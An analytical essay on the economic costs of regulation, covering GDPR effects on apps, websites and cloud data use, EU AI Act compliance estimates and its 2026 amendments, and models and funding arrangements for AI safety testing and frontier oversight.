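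### Google's own clean-up

Google may have removed many of the missing apps itself. It announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017, and Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *Response* that it then purged those whose developers had not updated them. Google Play lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Kollnig and Binns explain that Apple charges developers a yearly fee and had always cleared out old apps, so it had no backlog to remove.

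Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies, but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also found that 42% of apps made in the EU left in the year after the GDPR took effect, compared with between 38% and 50% in each of six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign of how far the law reaches. A worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern, so the comparison doesn't favor their explanation.

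The fall in app launches is better evidence that the GDPR did harm, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. But launches began to fall before the law applied. Developers may have been preparing for it, or the market for apps may have been filling up.

Few people were using the old apps, so their loss probably did little harm, whether Google or their developers removed them. There is also little sign that their removal reduced tracking in the store. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) studied nearly two million Android apps and found only limited change in how many contained trackers from other companies. It matters more whether the law prevented useful new apps, and the evidence doesn't settle that. Google could settle part of the dispute by publishing which apps it removed and which ones their developers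 withdrew.

### Websites keep Google and drop its rivals

Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and play videos, and these vendors often receive data about each visitor. For *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) used a program to visit more than 27,000 popular websites from a French internet address 14 times between May and December 2018, recording which vendors each site contacted. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site contacted 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5.

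Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration by adding the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares. Ten equal vendors would score 1,000 (10 × 10²), and five would score 2,000 (5 × 20²). The score for all vendors rose from 146 to 171 in the first week, which means that small vendors lost proportionally more customers than large ones.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after 1 week | Vendors per site after 27 weeks | Concentration after 1 week | Concentration after 27 weeks |
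|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | +22.9% | +123.6% | +4.9% | +56.5% |
| All vendors | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |

Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google's and Facebook's vendors, concentration would have fallen by 6%. Visitors' choices don't seem to explain the rise in concentration, because it was similar on sites with and without tools for requesting consent.

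Large vendors may have had better products, or websites may have trusted them more to follow the law. A site cannot easily inspect how 14 vendors handle its visitors' data, so it treats a familiar name as a guarantee, much as buyers treat brand names in Akerlof's account of used cars. A small vendor that handled data carefully could therefore lose customers just as a careless one could. A familiar name was not an especially reliable guarantee, since France fined Google €100 million over its cookies in December 2020.

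The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. Sites may have become less careful when no fines came, but vendor use had also grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR and might have kept growing anyway. Johnson and colleagues had no group of unaffected websites for comparison, so they put more weight on the sudden drop than on the recovery.

Sites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many, possibly because the law bases the maximum fine on a company's worldwide revenue. A company that earns €1 billion a year, of which €20 million comes from Europe, risks a fine of up to €40 million, or two years of its European revenue. For a company that earns all of its €1 billion in Europe, the same fine is about two weeks of revenue. The first company therefore has a much stronger reason to be cautious or to leave Europe.

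### Visitors who opted out

Firms that complied also lost data about customers who refused consent. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, compared online travel sites inside and outside the EU, using records from a company that works with many of them. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers. Those who remained were worth more to advertisers on average, which made up for part of the loss.

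According to MIT Sloan, the users who remained after others opted out were 8% more trackable, probably because many of those who opted out had already been protecting their privacy in other ways. Someone who deletes cookies after every visit looks like a new customer each time, so four visits by one person appear in the data as four people who never came back. When these people opt out, the remaining records are easier to interpret.

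The average value of the remaining 87.5% of consumers would have to rise by about 14% to replace all the lost revenue. A 10% rise would leave the company with about 96% of its earlier revenue. The people who left were the least useful to advertisers, which is roughly the opposite of adverse selection. But the people who consented became easier to predict because others had refused, so some of the company's relief came from their loss of privacy.

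### A surcharge on data

The GDPR also changed how ordinary businesses use data. Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider to compare about 16,000 European firms with a similar number of American ones, allowing for differences in industry and earlier cloud use. By the second year after the law took effect, European firms were storing about 26% less data and using about 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. Slower growth alone could explain the storage gap, even if firms deleted nothing.

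Some firms may have moved their data to another provider or to their own servers. But the results were similar for firms that used only this provider, and for start-ups, which seldom own servers.

To estimate the cost, Demirer and colleagues treated the GDPR as a hidden surcharge on data and worked out how large it must have been to change firms' behaviour as much as it did. Past price changes suggested that when data become 10% more expensive relative to computing, firms reduce their ratio of data to computing by only 3 to 4%. A small change in the ratio therefore points to a large surcharge. If the ratio falls by 8% and the response rate is 0.4, the surcharge is roughly

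8% / 0.4 = 20%.

The law raised firms' storage costs by an estimated 22.4% on average. Storage is a small part of most firms' costs, so their total production costs rose by much less, from about 0.1% in manufacturing to 0.6% in software. Across the European industries studied, the increase totals about €18 billion a year.

The surcharge was about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. These figures leave out fixed costs such as a data protection officer, so the full difference is probably wider. They also cover only firms that used the cloud both before and after the GDPR took effect, so they miss any small firm that closed or never opened because of it.

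### When the burden peaks in the middle

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, estimates that the share of wages American employers spent on staff who deal with government rules rose with employer size up to about 500 employees and then fell. The estimates come from data on the jobs at individual workplaces and the tasks those jobs involve.

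Many American rules exempt small employers, which may explain the difference from the GDPR results. A growing firm can lose its exemptions before it is large enough to spread the cost of a compliance department. The study also covers all kinds of regulation and counts only labour, so it does not contradict the finding that small firms paid the highest surcharge on data.

### Uneven enforcement and relief for small firms

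National regulators enforce the GDPR, and in a European survey, 21 of 30 said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Regulators did not fine websites or their vendors over trackers until the end of 2020. Meanwhile, many sites loaded trackers before visitors agreed to them.

Johnson and colleagues cite research finding that advertising prices fall by half without cookies. A site that earns €10 million a year from advertising could therefore lose €5 million a year by giving them up. If it kept them and faced a 1% chance each year of the maximum €20 million fine, its expected penalty would be only €200,000 a year. Strict compliance would have put a site at a large disadvantage.

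But small firms cannot count on regulators to ignore them. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines worth more than €3 billion. Two fines, against Meta and Amazon, made up more than half of that total, but a quarter of all the fines were below €2,000. European firms with stricter national regulators seemed to cut their data storage by about 6 percentage points more than firms with less strict ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

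The GDPR already exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from recording how they use personal data, unless they handle it regularly, as almost any firm with a payroll does. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and requiring records from organisations below it only when their use of data is likely to pose a high risk. This would help firms of the size at which the American burden peaks, as well as smaller ones. They would still have to secure their data and answer customers' requests, and those costs grow with the amount of data they hold.

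## The cost of the EU AI Act and who in the supply chain carries it

The EU's AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, but its most expensive duties have not yet taken effect. Economists therefore can't measure its effects the way they measured the GDPR's, and must rely on forecasts and theory. The best-known forecasts differ by a factor of about 15, mainly because a widely repeated figure of 17% applies to far fewer AI systems than many readers assumed.

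### Providers, deployers and risk classes

The Act sets duties mostly according to what an AI system is for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are safety components of products such as medical devices. For chatbots and image generators, the duties are mostly to disclose that they are AI or to label what they produce, and there are almost no duties for a spam filter. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

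Suppose a software vendor uses another company's language model to build a program that ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers. The vendor is the "provider" of a high-risk system and has most of the duties. It must manage risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Most providers of stand-alone systems can certify their own compliance, but some biometric systems and many products with AI built in need an outside assessor.

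An employer that uses the program is the deployer. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers about it. If the employer substantially changes the program or sells it under its own name, it takes on the vendor's duties too.

The vendor pays for its initial documentation and quality procedures before it sells anything. Monitoring, incident reports and upkeep of the procedures then cost money every year, and so do the people the employer assigns to oversee the AI system.

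### Where the 17% came from

The European Commission paid for the main cost study before it proposed the law. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks that five planned requirements would involve. They took the time for each task from the German government's standard tables, priced it at €32 an hour, and added the cost of extra staff and outside services. Their reference system cost €170,000 to develop.

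| Requirement | Cost per system per year |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about €29,000, or 17.2% of the system's €170,000 cost. It covers 343 hours of work, plus a fifth of an employee's time and about €5,500 of purchases, mostly security testing. Companies the researchers consulted thought the labour rate of €32 an hour was too low. If labour cost twice as much, the total would be about €53,000, or 31% of the system's cost.

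Many firms would do some of this work without a law. Renda and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the extra cost to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025, but they had no data on what firms already did. They assumed that IT companies were doing half of the required work and that other industries would partly catch up. If other industries didn't catch up, the reduction would be only about 9%.

The 17% therefore applies to a high-risk system whose maker isn't already doing any of the required work. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* instead described it as 17% of "total AI investment costs". The Center for Data Innovation calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. The Center is part of ITIF, a think tank whose funders include large technology companies.

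CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the Center had ignored both the work firms already do and the small share of AI that is high-risk. The study put that share at 10%. Its highest forecast of European AI spending in 2025 was €66.3 billion, and 17.2% of that is €11.4 billion. With both corrections, the cost falls to

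€11.4 billion × 0.10 × 0.64 ≈ €0.73 billion.

The 10% is also an assumption. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, while the Center counted more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors as high-risk. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors; software that grades students is high-risk, for example, but school timetabling software is not. CEPS has the stronger argument, but its total may be too low. The study calls the €29,277 an annual cost but multiplies it only by that year's AI spending, which leaves out systems that customers bought earlier and still use.

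### What a small firm would pay

The 17% figure excludes the cost of a quality management system, which Renda and colleagues estimated at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system. That is plausible for a medical device maker but much less so for a new software company.

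A firm can use the same quality system for all its products. The table spreads the midpoint of the set-up cost over five years, then adds maintenance and the €18,629 for each product.

| High-risk systems the firm sells | Yearly cost per system | Share of a €170,000 development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €142,000 | 84% |
| 5 | €43,000 | 26% |
| 20 | €25,000 | 15% |

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, warned in a paper (Voss, 2022) that the Act's cost would cut an average small or medium-sized firm's profits by 40%. He assumed revenue of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, so the firm would lose about €400,000 of its €1 million profit. Most of that is the set-up cost, and maintenance in later years would take only about 7% of profits. But a firm with €1 million in revenue and the same margin would lose 71% of its profits to maintenance alone.

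Later work has not independently checked the Commission study's cost estimates. Intellera (2022) built on that study to estimate costs for small firms. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) questioned AI start-ups and venture capital firms while the law was still a draft, so it recorded their expectations.

It is also unclear who would end up paying. Renda and colleagues assumed that developers, deployers and end users would share the cost equally. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the study for calculating only total costs, without examining how much firms would pass on to consumers or whether small firms would suffer more. An equal split would be a coincidence, since a vendor of hiring software, for example, can pass on little of the cost if employers can easily go back to reading applications themselves.

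### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for providers and deployers. It also added two bans.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
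| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2, 2026 for those already on sale |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

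In December 2026, the vendor of hiring software does not yet have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, while the developer of the language model the software uses has had duties under the Act for over a year.

The Omnibus also narrowed some duties permanently. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now they must only support that understanding. AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as having a safety function, although it can still be high-risk if its failure would endanger people. Machinery makers will follow rules written for their own industry.

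All small and medium-sized firms, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, may now use a simplified quality management system that was previously limited to firms with fewer than ten. This should reduce the largest fixed cost, but the saving depends on how many procedures regulators let small firms skip. Small firms also face lower maximum fines. The maximum for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A firm with €2 million in revenue could therefore be fined at most €60,000.

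### Whether the delay was fair

The official reason for the delay is that governments were not ready. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise firms and approve assessors. The European Union acknowledges that this produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Without a standard, the vendor of hiring software must decide for itself how much testing is enough. A careful vendor would probably test too much and might have to repeat the work when the standard appeared, while a careless one would test little and argue that the law was vague.

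The delay also hurts people whom biased software rejects for a job or a loan. They must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, although older laws against discrimination still apply. It also hurts firms that prepared on time, which now carry costs that their competitors can postpone. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Commission proposed the changes on November 19, 2025, and that legislators then fast-tracked them to beat the August deadline. They published the final text on July 24, 2026, only nine days before the duties would have begun, so a vendor that could not risk breaking the law had to finish preparing for the original deadline.

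Maintaining a quality system through the extra 16 months costs that vendor about €95,000 at the Commission study's prices. It may recover some of this if employers prefer software that already meets the requirements. But the delay rewarded firms that had counted on one, which may lead some firms to start preparing later for the new deadline.

An exemption for older systems adds to the problem. If a vendor sells the first copy of its hiring software to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply in full. The first vendor loses its exemption if it significantly changes the design, so it has a reason to put off improvements, including those that would make the software safer.

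### How a weak standard can lower safety

Regulators also have to decide which company in the supply chain should meet a standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and an adapter that turns it into a product, as the hiring vendor does. The developer brings the model to a safety level of s₀, at a cost of s₀². The adapter raises this to s, at a cost of (s − s₀)². Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals s, and the two companies agree on how to divide it before they start work. If they divide it equally, their profits are

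developer: s/2 − s₀²

adapter: s/2 − (s − s₀)².

With no regulation, the adapter adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the adapter, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already slightly safer than that, but the developer can now do nothing and leave the adapter to reach 0.49 alone. The work costs the adapter 0.2401 and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.245 with no effort, up from 0.1875, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

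The developer could not have done this without the rule, because the adapter would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 cuts it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share of the revenue, some weak requirement on the adapter backfires. In their version of the example, the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule, and the developer takes about 88% of the revenue while the adapter makes no profit.

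The table shows what happens under other rules if the split stays equal.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Adapter 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

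A strict rule for the adapter alone makes the product just as safe as strict rules for both the developer and the adapter. But the developer then contributes only enough to keep the adapter from quitting, and takes all the profit.

When both companies have to meet a standard, both earn more than with no regulation. They could not reach this result by promising each other to do more. If the developer kept its promise and contributed 0.5, the adapter would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. The developer would expect this and contribute less. Regulation makes both promises binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

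The AI Act regulates both developers and adapters, and the developers' duties began first, so it is currently closest to the table's fourth row. The match is loose because most developers of general-purpose models only have to provide documentation and respect copyright, while those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Once the high-risk duties begin, a developer of a less capable model could still leave the safety work to its customers. The model behind the table also assumes that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety, whereas buyers in Akerlof's used-car market could not see a car's quality.

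### Paying for safety through access fees

A second model casts doubt on how often weak standards backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers.

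A safer model saves the firms money, so the developer can charge them more for it, but only by part of what they save. Suppose extra safety training would save ten firms €10,000 each, and the developer could raise each firm's fee by half of that, gaining €50,000 in total. If the training costs €70,000, the developer won't do it, even though the firms would save €100,000 between them. The firms would be better off paying for the training jointly, but each negotiates alone.

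Tsoy finds that developers earn more and invest more in safety when they charge a flat subscription, which doesn't discourage use, than when they charge for each use.

Firms in Tsoy's model top up the developer's safety work to the level they want. If a firm wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety training, it adds 60 when the developer provides 40, and 30 when the developer provides 70. A minimum standard for the firms never reduces total safety in this model, but it can in Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' developer agrees on its share before it does any safety work, whereas Tsoy's negotiates its fee after the firms know how safe the AI model is, so neglecting safety lowers its fee.

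Very strict rules can still reduce profits enough that firms stop using the AI model or the developer leaves the market. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the developer, partly funded by taxing the companies that benefit, might solve the underinvestment. Both models assume perfect enforcement, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophic risks, so neither is a good guide to how much regulation the most dangerous systems need.

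### Who signed the code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. The large Chinese developers did not sign either.

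A company can legally refuse to sign the code of practice, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta could not have been fined in the first year, because the Commission's power to fine these developers began only on August 2, 2026. Signatories can also be fined. The Omnibus states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies.

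Any cost to Meta so far is therefore likely to be extra legal work, which outsiders can't see. Future fines are the larger risk because they can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $5 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. If refusing to sign raised Meta's chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be about $50 million.

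## Who pays for testing frontier models

European law makes the developers of the most capable AI models assess serious risks themselves. Since developers have an interest in a favourable result, governments and some developers also want outsiders to test these models. There are four main ways to pay the outsiders.

| Who pays first | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | US fee for reviewing a new drug, if the application includes clinical data | $4.3 million per application in fiscal year 2025 |
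| The state | Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million in initial funding in 2023 |
| The industry, through a levy | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies | Budget of about $400 million in 2025 |
| Donors to the evaluator | METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models | About $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, in 2024 |

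*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also recommends that each developer engage at least one outside evaluator. Under either approach, the company that creates the risk pays for the test, but it may also choose the tester, as New York employers do for hiring audits. A drug company can't choose its reviewers, because it pays the regulator, which picks them.

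A charge per model burdens small developers most. A $4.3 million fee is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and more than a fifth for one with $20 million. The US drug regulator can waive its fee for a small company's first application.

State funding spares small developers this problem, but the government's budget limits how much testing happens. The American counterpart of Britain's institute had up to $10 million in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to strengthen the American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

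A levy can spare small firms too. The accounting board divides most of its costs among public companies by market value and exempts those worth less than $75 million. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and charges them fees. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and Congress has passed laws for it to enforce.

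A regulator funded by a levy may also come to depend on its largest payers. Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the largest American bank ever to fail, had supplied 12 to 15% of its regulator's income. Frontier AI is more concentrated than banking. If three developers with revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion paid a levy in proportion to revenue, the largest would supply half the money.

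METR doesn't charge the companies whose models it tests, although some have given it free access and computing credits. Donors can protect an evaluator from losing a client over a bad report, but a developer can still refuse to give the evaluator access.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits of factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the existing system and changed the rules for the other 233.

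The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the second group. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings were just below the limit. If all the reported violations were real, then out of every 100 plants, 93 passed and 52 of those should have failed. A clean plant therefore gained little from passing, much like the owner of a good car in Akerlof's market.

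Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ from one another), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Apparently some owners had been polluting because they could count on a false report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the bonus. Both would be harder to arrange for AI, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whereas an engineer can simply put a second probe in a chimney. Random assignment would also be difficult, because it needs interchangeable auditors and few organisations can test a frontier model.

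Still, the central pool could let developers pay for testing through a levy without giving them any say over which evaluator they get.

### A voluntary 30 days

If a test delays a release, the delay may cost more than the testers' fees. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order stated it created no mandatory licence.

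Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and identified those partners to officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration had cleared a broad launch by July 8.

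Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, and explains his reasoning more fully in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, as a licensing authority would. OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so Conner doubts that its consent was free. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

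Just Security argues that the order could not have created a mandatory permit, because no statute supports one and the courts would quickly stop it. That is a good reason to doubt the system would survive a legal challenge, but a developer facing a 30-day wait has little reason to file a lawsuit that would probably last longer. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended both June restrictions within weeks.

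In some ways this is worse for developers than an ordinary licence, which usually comes with published criteria and a deadline. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has kept it secret, so developers can't easily plan launches around it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary and suggests a political motive, since the administration and the company were already fighting over military uses of Claude. If officials treated companies differently for political reasons, a developer could not lower its costs by making a safer model.

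Cooperating with the government can expose a developer to delays. OpenAI had shown the government its plans before the launch, which gave officials the chance to ask for a delay. A developer that kept quiet might have launched on time, but it would have risked a forced withdrawal later.

### What 30 days costs

Suppose a developer finishes a model on June 1 and its only serious rival will have an equally good one on August 1. Until then, the new model earns the developer an extra $200 million a month in profit, of which $50 million comes from customers who use AI more and $150 million from customers who leave the rival. Once the rival catches up, the extra profit falls to $50 million a month. These figures are invented, and the table treats 30 days as a month.

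| Extra profit, $ million | June | July | August | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 200 | 200 | 50 | 450 |
| Both wait 30 days | 0 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Only the developer waits | 0 | 200 | 50 | 250 |

Waiting costs the developer $50 million if its rival also waits and $200 million if it doesn't. A shared delay pushes the developer's two-month lead to later in the year, but waiting alone cuts that lead to one month. The $150 million difference would be the same if both models had been ready on June 1, because a rival that launched alone would take that much from the developer that month.

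At the same invented rates, losing 19 days of sales, as Anthropic did with Fable, would cost about $127 million while rivals kept selling. Delaying GPT-5.6 completely for 12 days would cost $80 million. The real costs could be quite different. OpenAI could still serve its chosen partners, whereas Anthropic had to cut off customers already using its model.

Of the $200 million, $150 million is a transfer from the developer to the rival, so society loses the other $50 million plus whatever users would have gained from having the better model sooner. If users would have gained another $50 million, the wait is worthwhile as long as it prevents $10 billion of damage in at least one release out of 100.

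Giving the government 30 days of access delays a release by less than 30 days if officials test the model while the developer runs its own final tests. A developer that already spends three weeks on those tests would lose only nine days. But a start-up with one product, $60 million in the bank and costs of $10 million a month would use up a sixth of its money during a full 30-day wait. It might not survive two or three such waits, even if every competitor had to wait as well.

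### Amodei's proposals

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed making several kinds of oversight compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), they apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Proposal | Main cost | Developers likely to bear most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments when training or internal use begins | Staff time | The smallest ones covered, relative to revenue |
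| Testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training or release | Fees and delay | Those whose models fail |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Salaries and security | Depends on who pays the evaluators |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Slower research | Those with the strongest new models |
| Limits on capability until safety catches up | Postponed models | Those that reach the limits first |

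The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and how much research time the developer loses depends on how much the new model helps its researchers. If the model makes them 30% faster, they would do in 75 days without it what they could do in 58 days with it, so the developer loses about 17 days. If it doubles their speed, the developer loses more than five weeks. The wait therefore delays research more as AI gets better at AI research, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait is most needed.

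Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would set it back about three days at the 30% rate. It has also put off training its next model for at least six weeks. Amodei points out that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited the full 90 days alone might lose its lead. A law would bind its American rivals, but not Chinese developers, which he estimates are at most six to twelve months behind.

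Enforcement would matter as much here as it does for stakes. Outsiders can see a product launch, but they can't easily see which model a company's researchers are using. A developer that secretly broke the rule would gain several weeks on those that followed it. The evaluators inside each company might catch this if they had enough access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

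### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

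Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh less on large companies. But a firm that adapts a small model for an insurance company is far from the frontier, and Amodei's rules would not cover it. The objection applies better to a medium-sized developer, which would have to start paying for assessments and auditors, and face delays, just as it became good enough to challenge the leaders. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can become a "competitive moat" in this way.

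Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Its shares had begun trading by November, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the day of that month's proposals. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to do the company much harm, although other news may also have moved the price.

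Some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. Both policies would add to Anthropic's costs. Also, not all large developers want a regulator. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national regulator was a flawed idea.

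The 30-day example suggests why developers' motives are hard to judge. A developer that sincerely wants to wait pays $200 million if it waits alone and $50 million if a law makes its rival wait too. It would therefore lobby for a law that binds its competitors, and so would a developer that only wanted to hold them back. It is better to judge the plan by how much a new challenger would have to pay, which depends largely on how the law defines the frontier.

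### Counting operations

Most proposals draw that line partly by computing power. A threshold of 10^26 covers models whose training used more than that many arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, a rough estimate for the main stage of training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the threshold.

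Such a threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. Few start-ups could afford that, and none would reach the threshold by accident. A developer can also work out before training whether the law will apply, without paying anyone to test the model.

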